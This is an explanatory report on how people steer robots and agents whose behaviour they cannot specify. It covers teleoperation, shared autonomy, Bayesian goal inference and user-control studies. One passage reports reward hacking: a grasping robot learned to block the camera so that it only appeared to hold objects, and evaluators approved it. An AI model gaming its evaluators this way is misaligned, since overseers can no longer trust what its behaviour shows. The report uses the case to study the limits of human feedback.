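# When humans can steer but not specify: how people and machines should share control

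## What does it mean to steer behaviour you cannot specify?

People usually tell a robot or a software agent what to do by describing the task or by showing it an example of the task done properly. For some behaviour they can do neither, but they may still be able to push the machine in the right direction while it works, or say which of two attempts was better. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built several ways of using such partial input. These differ in how much effort they require from people, how reliably the machine infers what a person wants, and what happens after a mistake. It is also unclear which of them still work once the machine is better at the task than the person guiding it.

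Eating with a robot arm is a good example. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues asked people to use a joystick to guide a fork, held by a robot arm, to one of three bites of food on a plate. The joystick moved along two axes but the arm's hand moved along six, counting rotations, so the joystick controlled two at a time and a button switched between three modes. A human arm can reach forward and tilt the fork in a single movement, but doing this with the joystick takes a series of small movements with button presses in between. According to interviews that Javdani and colleagues cite, people who own such arms generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

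The person can't write the movement down either. They can name the bite but not the joint angles, and many goals, such as how large a piece to cut or exactly where to set down a cup, lie on a continuum that words don't describe precisely. But they can watch the fork, see that it is drifting towards the wrong bite, and know which way it should go.

### Four abilities

The joystick case distinguishes four abilities that are easy to confuse. A person may be able to describe a behaviour, in words, numbers or code, precisely enough for a machine to carry it out. They may also be able to demonstrate it by performing the whole task while the machine records, to recognise it when they see or feel it, or to redirect it by saying or showing which way is better from here. Specifying a behaviour requires describing or demonstrating it, but a person who can only recognise or redirect it can still steer.

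Even experienced people can still demonstrate a task badly. The Stanford AI Lab had several people use a joystick to move a robot arm smoothly around an obstacle to a black pad. One of them had long experience of controlling robots, but still produced a choppy movement that stopped short of the pad. A machine that copied this recording faithfully would also move choppily. For some robots, demonstration is almost impossible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a person has no natural way to act out the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

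The gap between recognising what you want and describing it is harder to measure, because an experimenter seldom knows what a person has in mind. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, avoided this problem by showing people an image that an image generator had produced and asking them to get the same model to produce it again from a written prompt. People could see the target and the model could make it, so any failure was a failure of steering. Across ten models and 554 target images, other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. Revising the prompt helped little. After five tries, the last image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%, and rewriting the prompt without any knowledge of the target achieved more than half of that improvement.

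Vafa and colleagues then let people choose among suggested images instead of rewriting the prompt, and the improvement more than doubled. Some of the credit belongs to the suggestions, which came from a system trained for the purpose, so the experiment is not a clean contest between words and choices. Image models have also moved on since early 2025. But the experiment comes with a piece of bookkeeping that will outlast the particular models. The distance between what a person wants and what they get is the sum of two gaps:

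shortfall = (best possible result − best result the machine can produce) + (best result the machine can produce − result the person actually obtains)

Better machines shrink the first gap but don't necessarily shrink the second. In this study, larger models in the same family were only marginally easier to steer.

### Three cases on the grid

A simulated one-legged robot doing a backflip is the standard example of behaviour that people recognise but cannot demonstrate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called it "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Staff still spent two hours writing a reward function, a numerical score for each attempt that a machine can be trained to maximise. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on people's choices between video clips.

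Since then, language models have largely taken over writing reward functions. In *Eureka*, one such system, the model writes a score as program code, reads statistics from the training run and revises the code. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), its scores beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This makes description much less work, but evidence from a benchmark called BIRD suggests that the problem remains. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that 9 of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl reached more than three quarters of the reference score, and that two human raters judged all nine unnatural. This is a small sample, but the raters saw at once something that the score had left out, which was also the problem with the backflip.

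The second case is the gait of a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves or assists the wearer's legs. Wearers struggle to score a gait reliably out of ten, and they cannot demonstrate a walk that the machine itself produces. But they can say which of two gaits felt better or ask for a longer or shorter step, and *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of feedback. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven people used a thumbstick to adjust the timing of the assistance until it felt right, which took about eleven minutes on average. Their preferred settings varied widely, so no designer could have specified one setting that suited them all.

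Designing a large program belongs elsewhere on the grid, because a person can describe much of what they want. Developers tend to leave out what they take for granted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, found that they have trouble putting goals into words, and that without detailed instructions the agents make brittle decisions where a human colleague would fill in the rest. One participant gave the example of an instruction to stop at a point T, where a good solution would add a setting for how long to stop, even though the instruction doesn't mention one. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers have the agent interview them before it writes anything. Its questions draw out details they could not have listed unprompted. Decisions in coding sessions are divided along similar lines. Anthropic's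 *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

| Behaviour | Describe | Demonstrate | Recognise | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm brings a bite of food | The bite, but not the movement | Slowly and in pieces | Yes, by watching | Yes, with a joystick |
| Simulated robot does a backflip | Roughly, as a score | No | Yes, by watching | By choosing the better attempt |
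| Exoskeleton gait is comfortable | Not reliably | No | Yes, by feel | Yes: longer step, shorter step |
| Large program is well designed | In good part, minus what goes unsaid | In fragments of code | If the person knows the field | Yes, above all while planning |

Most of what follows depends on the "recognise" column, but people's ability to recognise the behaviour they want has limits. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects using people's judgements of video clips. The evaluators approved clips in which the robot only appeared to be holding the object, so it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera.

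### Four feedback channels

A feedback channel is a way for a person's input to change what a machine does, either immediately or after training. We compare four channels here, and use "operator" to mean the person who drives, supervises or corrects the machine in any of them.

In direct teleoperation, the operator commands every movement, as users of assistive arms did at the time of the feeding study. In corrective intervention, the machine acts by itself until the operator takes over or adjusts it, and then it resumes. For example, if the arm heads for the wrong bite, the operator moves the fork across and lets go. In shared autonomy, the operator and machine both contribute to the same movement at the same time, so the operator might push towards a bite while the software tilts the fork. A comparison comes after the behaviour, when the operator looks at two stretches of it and judges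 which is better.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) classifies human input differently, by whether a person judges the behaviour or shows how to do it, and by whether the input is absolute ("this is the right action") or relative ("a bit more force"). The second distinction matters most for corrective interventions, which can be either absolute or relative. An operator who takes over has to know how to do that part of the task, but one who only nudges the robot does not, and the paper describes robots that became better at a task than the people who had nudged them. Relative input takes less mental effort from the teacher but carries less information, so the machine may need more of it. It also works only for actions that vary by degree, such as how hard a robot brakes, and not for a programmer's choice between two databases.

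### Controlling the machine now, teaching it for later

A push on the joystick moves the fork and also provides evidence about what the operator wants. A machine that records this evidence can use it later. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a person who shoves a robot away or switches it off in a panic. That intervention should change both what the robot is doing and what it does the next time it is about to make the same mistake.

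Human input can change what a machine is doing now, or it can be used to train the machine's later behaviour. Direct teleoperation, corrective interventions and shared autonomy can do both, because they alter the movement under way and can be recorded for training. Comparisons can only be used for training, because the person judges the behaviour after it is over. This hardly matters for an image generator, since a bad image can be discarded, but a comparison can't undo a robot's mistake, such as spilling soup.

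Teaching usually changes the machine's policy, the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the machine passes through and actions it takes. Human input can improve the policy in two main ways. The machine can imitate the operator directly, adjusting the policy towards what the operator did in each situation. Or it can first estimate a reward function from the input and then train a policy to score highly on it. The second way is less direct, but it suits cases where somebody can tell a good trajectory from a bad one even though nobody can supply the right action.

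Many of the robots in later sections run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Because a VLA starts from a description, it is limited by what descriptions can convey. "Bring me a piece of melon" is enough to start the arm moving, but it does not specify the angle of the fork, the pace, or how close to the mouth the fork should stop.

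### A model of noisy choices

To learn a reward function from what people do, a machine needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. People err, so it cannot treat every push or judgement as the truth. The usual assumption is the noisy choice model: people pick better options exponentially more often, but not always. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β says how dependable the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the choice carries no information. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost without fail. With two options only the difference in reward counts, and the formula becomes

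P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

At β = 1, a person chooses an option that is better by 2 about 88% of the time.

Jeon and colleagues showed that this formula covers nearly every kind of input, as long as we can say what the options were and which trajectory each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. With an off switch, the person can press it, which stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, or leave it alone, which stands for whatever the robot was about to do. A physical correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, each of which would have changed the robot's path differently. To infer what the person wants, the machine starts with a range of candidate reward functions, calculates how likely a person with each one would have been to make this choice, and gives more weight to the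 candidates that make the choice more likely.

To infer what a person wants from their choices, a machine needs to know what options they had. In a comparison it knows them exactly, but in a correction or a demonstration it has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. For example, a joystick user might steer left because the current mode offers no way to tilt the fork. A machine that assumes they could have tilted it will wrongly conclude that they prefer going left.

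The formula also implies that people rarely make mistakes when the difference between the options is large. Human raters sometimes slip on easy questions too, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. With adjustments like this, the formula has remained in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

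### Three tests

This report judges each of the four channels by three tests. The first is the burden on the operator: how long the work takes, how much input it needs, and how tiring people find it. Researchers often measure the last of these with NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The second is intent inference, or how well the machine estimates what the operator wants from what the operator does. A machine that infers intent badly can be more trouble than one that does not infer it at all. The third is recovery from error, both during the attempt where the error occurs and in later attempts, when the operator may no longer be watching.

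*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of shared autonomy, measured how closely the robot's guess matched the user's goal and how often the guess changed during a trial. An interface that gave users feedback improved both, although the guessing software stayed the same. People who could tell what the robot had inferred gave it clearer input, so how well it inferred their intent depended partly on them.

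Some tests also mean different things for different channels. The same study had to leave direct teleoperation out of its measures of intent, because the machine infers nothing and so there is no guess to score. It cannot misread the operator, but the operator has to do all the work. Recovery means something different when people steer by comparing attempts. Their judgement comes too late to save the attempt, so the test is whether a policy trained on such judgements can recover on its own when something goes wrong.

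## What does it take to control a robot directly?

In direct teleoperation, the operator has to control even the parts of a movement that people make without thinking when they use their own arms. How hard this is depends largely on what the operator can see and how the equipment turns hand movements into robot movements.

### The control loop

Teleoperation is a loop. The operator watches the robot, directly or on a screen, and moves a hand, a joystick or a handheld controller. Software converts that movement into commands for the robot's joints. The robot moves, and the operator looks at the result and corrects it.

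In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices and 4 experts used their own hands to steer a simulated robot arm with a five-fingered hand to put a mug into a box. A sensor tracked the operator's hand, and retargeting software matched the robot's fingers to the operator's, although the robot could drive only six finger joints. Inverse kinematics then calculated the arm joint angles that would put the robot's wrist where the operator wanted it. The system repeated these steps 20 times a second. Operators saw a flat picture from one fixed camera, in which the robot's hand hid whatever was behind it. If the sensor lost track of the operator's hand, the arm sometimes moved in a way nobody had commanded, and the experimenter restarted the trial.

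Several steps add delay. A camera running at 30 frames a second supplies a new picture only every 33 milliseconds, the software needs time to estimate the hand's position and plan a motion, the arm needs time to catch up, and the operator then has to see the result. By then the correction may be out of date. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, asked ten people to type three letters on a keyboard with a robot hand. With an interface that followed the operator's arm by camera, the robot responded too late for a quick press and release, and the same key often registered several times. None of the ten typed the letters correctly with that interface.

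### One reach, three modes

A joystick avoids the problems of hand tracking but has too few axes, so the arm in the feeding study needed three modes.

Suppose a fork has to move forward, right and down while its tip turns to point at the plate. Mode 1 moves the fork forward or back and left or right, mode 2 moves it up or down and swivels it, and mode 3 tilts and rolls it. The operator pushes the stick diagonally, presses the button to switch modes, lowers the fork, presses again and tilts it. Because the tip is some way from the wrist, tilting the fork also shifts the tip off target, so the operator presses the button to return to mode 1 and corrects the position. The operator has used four moves and three button presses to do what a human arm does in one diagonal reach.

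In interviews for *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016), people who use robot arms every day named mode switching as a key problem. Even able-bodied people spent about 17.4% of their working time switching modes. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 11 non-disabled participants used a three-axis joystick to make a robot arm move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard controls, an average trial took 111.9 seconds and included 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses, or roughly one pause every two seconds.

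Some of this work comes from the controls rather than the task. Under the standard scheme, the same push on the joystick can turn the gripper in quite different ways, depending on the gripper's orientation. Wang and colleagues changed the axes so that "forward" always meant the direction in which the gripper pointed and a sideways push turned the wrist. The average trial then took 76.8 seconds, with 7.4 switches and 31.2 pauses, although the robot still did not infer what the person was trying to do. A third scheme, in which a neural network had learned to map the joystick to the arm, took 126.8 seconds.

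Software can also choose the mode. Herlant and colleagues used a simple rule, choosing the mode that would finish the movement soonest. *LAMS* (2025) uses a language model, which reduced manual switching and improved as the user repeated a task. The operator still makes every movement, but the software has to predict which one comes next.

### Measuring the burden

NASA-TLX asks people to rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale a high score means that the person thinks they did badly, so that high always means a heavier load. In the original version each scale runs from 0 to 100. Respondents also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload, which gives

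workload = sum of (rating × number of times picked) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, called the raw score. Some also shorten the scales or drop one, so scores are useful for comparing interfaces within a study but not across studies.

Kim and colleagues used an adapted raw score to compare three ways of steering the same arm and robot hand. In their own system, DexDirect, the operator drags the arm by a handle with one hand while a webcam tracks the fingers of the other so the robot hand can copy them. Motors hold up the arm's weight. This is still direct control because the operator determines every movement, but it requires standing next to the robot. The other two systems are TeleDex, which tracks a smartphone in the operator's hand, and AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's arm with a camera. Ten people new to all three systems did five short tasks, such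 as pulling a block from a Jenga tower and wiping a whiteboard.

DexDirect scored 2.01 for workload, TeleDex 3.08 and AnyTeleop 3.81. The gap was widest for mental strain. Compared with TeleDex, DexDirect reduced mental demand from 3.19 to 1.77 and frustration from 2.79 to 1.47, but raised physical demand from 2.72 to 3.23. Pushing the arm is tiring, but operators don't have to work out how their movements in the air will move the robot. The exact margins deserve some caution because the people who ran this comparison also designed DexDirect and rebuilt AnyTeleop for their own robot.

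A study by a group that was not promoting a new interface supports the same conclusion. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot three tasks by guiding its arm (kinesthetic teaching), by using a joystick controller, and by making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average time a person took to record a task.

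| Task | Guiding the arm | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a peg into a bowl | 88.0%, 17.4 s | 99.2%, 26.1 s | 92.7%, 38.2 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83.0%, 19.5 s | 80.3%, 39.2 s | 72.2%, 41.6 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58.1%, 24.0 s | 53.1%, 65.3 s | 48.8%, 74.8 s |

The joystick did best on the peg task, which mostly required moving straight down. It fell behind when people had to turn the gripper precisely, because they had to split the movement into parts and think about which button to press next. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated mental demand at 3.86 for the joystick, 3.71 for gestures and 1.71 for guiding the arm. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57. All participants found guiding the arm easiest, though two would rather use gestures in future.

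So the burden of remote control is mostly mental, and people can replace much of it with physical effort if they can stand beside the robot and push it. Someone who needs an assistive arm because they can't move their own usually can't do this, and an operator in another building can't either.

A better display can reduce the operator's mental load. Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the picture of the robot's hand with 11 dots and highlighted those on the thumb and index finger. Novices who saw this display succeeded in 73.5% of trials and had a workload of 67.2 out of 100, compared with 53.3% and 79.0 for novices who saw the whole hand. Experts who saw the whole hand succeeded in 90.0% of trials. Highlighting all 11 dots helped much less and produced the highest mental demand of any group. Only six novices used each display, and their results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

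### How operator skill limits what a robot learns

The same recordings often serve as training data, and then the operator's clumsiness outlasts the session. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, adjusts a policy to minimise

loss = −average of log π(action | situation)

where π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the operator took. The loss is lowest when the policy does what the operator did, including the hesitations. Nothing in the formula measures whether the mug ended up in the box.

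Throwing away failed attempts helps, but successful ones also differ in quality. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Siemens, describes novices who finish the task with wasted motion, repeated corrections or joints close to their limits, partly because of poor depth cues and awkward camera angles. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the consequences by training policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policies worked from a three-dimensional scan of the scene, those trained on expert data placed the mug within 20 seconds in 62% of episodes, and those trained on novice data in 46% to 54%. The novices with the thumb and index finger highlighted had collected the most successes, but their data produced the weakest of these policies. Their data produced the strongest novice policy when the policy received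 the positions of the dots instead of the scan, probably because these operators had relied on cues missing from the scan.

For some tasks, even skilled operators produce almost no usable demonstrations. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) tested three: carrying a plate of eight loose tomatoes with two grippers, passing a marker between grippers and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robot hand. In ten attempts at each task, operators using virtual-reality controllers succeeded once with the marker and never with the plate or the wine. Policies trained on such data failed every time.

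The operators could still say what went wrong, for example that the plate had tilted. Song and colleagues had a coding agent turn likely failures into rules that filter the operator's commands, then revise the rules using recordings of further attempts. One rule keeps the two grippers at the same height while they carry the plate. With the best version of the rules, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Policies trained on the recordings succeeded in 60% to 70% of attempts with the rules active, but without them the success rate was 0% on the tomatoes and 40% on the other two tasks. Because the software overrides some of what the operator does, this is no longer purely direct teleoperation.

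### Filtering and reinforcement learning

Another remedy is to filter out bad demonstrations after they are recorded, without changing anything for the operator. Filtering matters even for large pretrained policies, because a small share of poor demonstrations can do disproportionate damage during fine-tuning, according to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026). But bad demonstrations are hard to recognise. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) finds that scores based only on the recorded actions miss the defects that harm policies, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes works worse than choosing them at random.

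Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, instead estimate what each recording does to the policy. For every recorded moment they calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that moment would push the policy's parameters. They compare it with the gradients from a few demonstrations known to be good:

score of a moment = highest similarity between its gradient and any gradient from the good demonstrations

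They average the scores over each trajectory and keep the trajectories with the highest averages. From 100 recordings of a robot trying to grasp a banana, 40 of them failures, this produced a policy that succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival filter. But a filter can only select from what operators managed to do, so it would have had nothing to keep from the unaided attempts at carrying tomatoes.

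Reinforcement learning can go further than imitation, because it rewards results instead of resemblance to the operator. The robot first imitates the operator until it succeeds some of the time, then practises and strengthens whatever earns a high score. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), policies trained on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task succeeded 43.4% of the time on average across four tasks with a real robot, and 75.1% of the time after reinforcement learning. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) argue that pretrained VLAs are still not reliable enough for real use without such practice, which they use to teach a robot to plug in string lights and pot a pool ball. So an operator's skill limits the policy's initial performance more than its final performance, provided that someone can supply a score. For behaviour that people can recognise but not specify, that score may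 have to come from comparisons.

### Why people still drive robots by hand

Many forms of assistance need a list of possible goals or knowledge of what the user intends, and Wang and colleagues point out that both are hard to obtain. Direct teleoperation needs neither, so a person driving the arm can pick up an object that no designer anticipated, or change their mind halfway. They can also compensate for the machine's mistakes. In the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues noticed that users who kept some control adjusted the fork when the robot had slightly misjudged where the bite was.

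Teleoperation also supplies the first data for most robot policies. Song and colleagues describe the standard recipe as recording teleoperated demonstrations, fine-tuning a VLA on them and deploying it. People can record movements faster with a handheld gripper and no robot, but those recordings contain no robot commands, and a person may move in ways that the robot can't (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*). Teleoperation avoids both problems because the robot carries out the movement during the recording.

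Direct control takes up one person's time for each robot. Kim and colleagues had ten participants do 11 minutes of timed work with each interface. Together they recorded 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop, or about 262, 82 and 15 per operator-hour, for tasks that mostly take well under a minute. BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset from 2023, holds more than 60,000 trajectories. At those rates, one person would need about 230 hours to record that many with the fastest interface and nearly 4,000 with the slowest. These estimates assume that people keep up the pace of an 11-minute test. The sessions in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study lasted at most 90 minutes, so neither experiment measured how much operators slow down, or how much worse their demonstrations get, over a full shift.

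## How can a machine help before it knows what the operator wants?

A machine can take over part of this work only if it has some estimate of the operator's goal. Announcing every goal in advance would add a step to each movement and wouldn't help operators who change their minds halfway. In shared autonomy, the machine usually estimates the goal from the operator's joystick movements while the arm is moving. Early estimates are poor, so the machine must either act on a poor estimate or leave the operator to do most of the work alone.

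### Inferring the goal from joystick movements

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) sets out the method that the feeding study later used. The method starts with a list of possible goals, such as the three bites of food on the plate. It gives each goal a prior, which is the probability that the goal is the right one before the operator has touched the joystick. If nothing favours one bite over the others, each gets a prior of one third.

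The machine then needs a likelihood for every push on the joystick: the probability that the operator would push this way if they wanted a particular goal. This comes from the noisy choice model, with costs in place of rewards: the more a push would add to the cost of reaching the goal, the less likely it is. In symbols,

P(push | goal) = exp(V − Q)

where Q is the cost of making this push and then carrying on to the goal. V combines the costs of all the pushes the operator could have made, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

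Bayes' rule then updates the belief in each goal:

new belief = (likelihood × old belief) / (sum of likelihood × old belief over all goals)

Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and the machine starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. If every nudge is three times as likely under A as under B, belief in A rises to 0.75 after one nudge, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three. A nudge is three times as likely under A when it adds about 1.1 more units of cost to the route to B than to the route to A, because exp(1.1) is about 3.

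The machine learns the goal more slowly when the possible goals are close together. If A and B are close, a nudge might be only 1.1 times likelier under A, and it would take 24 nudges to reach a probability of 0.90. A joystick that sends 20 readings a second delivers 24 in 1.2 seconds, even if the operator has just held the stick in one position. Software that counts these as 24 independent pieces of evidence will calculate much too high a probability for A.

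The machine must also exclude its own movements from the evidence it uses to infer the operator's goal. Some earlier methods used only the arm's starting and current positions, which works if the operator caused all of the movement. With assistance, the machine caused part of it. If the machine favours A, moves the arm towards it and then treats that movement as evidence for A, it becomes more confident without the operator doing anything. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by updating the machine's beliefs only from the operator's joystick input.

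### Acting before the goal is clear

Many systems use an approach called predict-then-act, in which the machine picks the most likely goal and helps only when its confidence passes a threshold. The machine then either takes over or mixes its command with the operator's, depending on the system. The approach is easy to build, but the operator works alone until the machine is confident, even when some help would be useful whatever the goal. For example, a fork has to move towards the plate no matter which bite the person wants.

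Hindsight optimisation instead picks the action with the lowest expected remaining cost over all the goals:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (belief in the goal × remaining cost if that is the goal)

Suppose goal A is ahead and to the left, and goal B is ahead and to the right. Moving forward leaves a cost of 4 whichever goal the operator wants. Moving left leaves a cost of 3 if they want A and 8 if they want B, and moving right leaves a cost of 8 if they want A and 3 if they want B. The table applies these costs to the beliefs from the earlier example and adds a predict-then-act machine with a threshold of 0.95.

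| Nudges towards A | Belief in A | Forward | Left | Right | Hindsight optimisation | Predict-then-act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Forward | No help |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.8 | Forward | No help |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | Left | No help |
| 3 | 0.96 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 7.8 | Left | Heads for A |

If p is the probability the machine assigns to A, moving left has an expected cost of 8 − 5p, which is lower than the 4 for moving forward when p is above 0.8. Moving right is best when p is below 0.2, and moving forward is best in between.

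The benefit depends on where the goals are. If the arm is directly between two goals, no movement brings it closer to both. Javdani and colleagues point out that hindsight optimisation then gives more help as confidence in one goal grows, much as some predict-then-act systems do.

The machine can also treat all the ways of grasping a mug as a single goal, since the operator may be happy with any of them. It scores each grasp separately and uses the best one, so it doesn't have to work out which grasp the operator had in mind.

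### What the approximation ignores

To find the best action, the machine would have to plan for everything it might later learn about the goal. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, which is generally too hard to solve exactly. Hindsight optimisation makes the calculation manageable by assuming that the goal will be fully known after the machine's next step.

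If the machine's calculation assumes that the operator's goal will become clear anyway, it gives no value to finding out more. It ranks two otherwise equal movements the same even if one would make the operator's next push far more revealing, and it gives the machine no reason to pause and ask a question. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for a joystick, because the operator keeps supplying information unprompted and people would probably find constant questions frustrating. The argument is weaker for an operator who can give only an occasional signal.

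In their experiments they simplified further by calculating the remaining costs as if the operator would let go and the robot would finish the job alone. The robot then doesn't have to predict the operator's future pushes, but its calculation also ignores that the operator may want to do part of the job themselves.

### Feeding and grasping

In the feeding study, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested four control methods with 23 people: direct teleoperation, predict-then-act, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Predict-then-act helped only 31% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and until then people were in effect driving the fork themselves. A method that waits works poorly when small objects are close together, because the same joystick movements suit all of them until the fork is nearly there.

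The grasping study compared predict-then-act with hindsight optimisation. Ten people used each method to steer a robot arm to objects and pick them up. They finished faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimisation, which gave more help. But they felt less in control with it, and tended to prefer predict-then-act. This surprised Javdani and colleagues, because earlier work had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they gave up some control.

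Ten people with mixed opinions don't establish a general preference. But some of the method's behavior could bother an operator. In one trial shown in the 2015 paper, the arm moved by itself to the position with the lowest expected cost before the person gave any input.

### Keeping control

People who need assistive arms in daily life have more reason than most to want help. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, an expert user told interviewers that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. But reducing effort doesn't always make users more satisfied. For *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a wheelchair-mounted arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some drove the arm manually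 and others supervised it in an autonomous mode. By the end, both groups took about the same time to pick up and place objects. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but satisfaction did not increase correspondingly.

The manual group had also improved a great deal with practice, cutting their average time and the number of commands they gave. This improvement would not have shown up in a single session, and it may have made manual control more satisfying. But the two groups contained different people, and ten people are too few to rule out chance differences between the groups.

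Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people choose how much help they got. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, reached for objects and practised grasping and scooping movements. Between tasks they could ask for "more", "less", "little more" or "little less" help, and the experimenter adjusted the settings. If someone asked for more and then immediately for less, the next change was half as large. All 17 settled on a level they liked, and some chose to keep more control even though they performed worse with it.

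Even a machine that infers goals perfectly may take away something that users value. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave the robot the correct goal from the start, so participants' reactions could not be explained by distrust of a machine that might have guessed wrongly. The 24 participants picked up a small can several times, with the robot's share of the control ranging from none to all. As its share rose, people felt less that they were causing the movement. Across trials, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52).

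The participants didn't reject help, however. When Collier and colleagues gave them a dial to set the robot's share of control, they chose close to full autonomy in about 20% of trials and no assistance in under 5%. In just over half of the trials, the average setting was at or near the halfway mark. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the dial started there every time, which may have biased people towards that setting. In two thirds of the trials, people didn't change the setting once the trial had begun. According to *SARI* (2022), surveys have similarly found that disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control.

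People who get help can even feel more in control than people who don't. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used two robot arms for tasks such as putting blocks in a cup and test tubes in a rack. One group had no help and rated their overall control at 5.80 on a scale from 0 to 10. A second group got help based on the positions of the objects and arms, and rated their control at 6.50. A third group got help when software estimated from their faces, heart signals and arm movements that they were struggling, and rated their control at 7.40.

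The software's emotion readings can hardly explain all of this, because they were correct only 26% of the time. The groups had ten people each, and the assisted groups reported more mental workload on the first two tasks. A plausible reason for the higher ratings is that these tasks were hard, and people who keep missing a hole with a test tube don't feel much in control without help. Collier and colleagues used a simple reaching task, in which unaided people already felt in control of the arm.

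### Where goal inference fails

Bayes' rule divides probability among the goals on the machine's list. If the operator's goal isn't on the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the machine may assign a high probability to another goal that lies in the same direction.

Suppose the operator wants a salt shaker that stands some way beyond A, but only A and B are on the list. Each push has a probability of 0.03 under A and 0.01 under B. Neither goal explains the pushes well, but each push is three times as likely under A, so after three pushes the machine's belief in A is 0.96, just as if the operator wanted A. The machine will then steer towards A and resist when the operator tries to go past it.

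One remedy is to add "something else" to the list with a prior of 0.1 and split the rest equally between A and B. If someone who wants something else makes any given push with a probability of 0.1, belief in "something else" is 0.89 after the same three pushes. An operator who wants A would make pushes that fit A better. If each of those pushes has a probability of 0.3 under A and 0.1 under B, belief in A still reaches 0.96 after three pushes. These numbers are hard to choose for real people, whose pushes may be erratic because of tremor or a poor camera view.

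*GUIDER* (2026), a system for inferring what operators want to grasp, describes a related approach by Zurek and colleagues. Their robot checks whether any goal it knows still explains what the user is doing, and returns control when its confidence drops. This stops the robot from getting in the way, but the user then has to finish without help.

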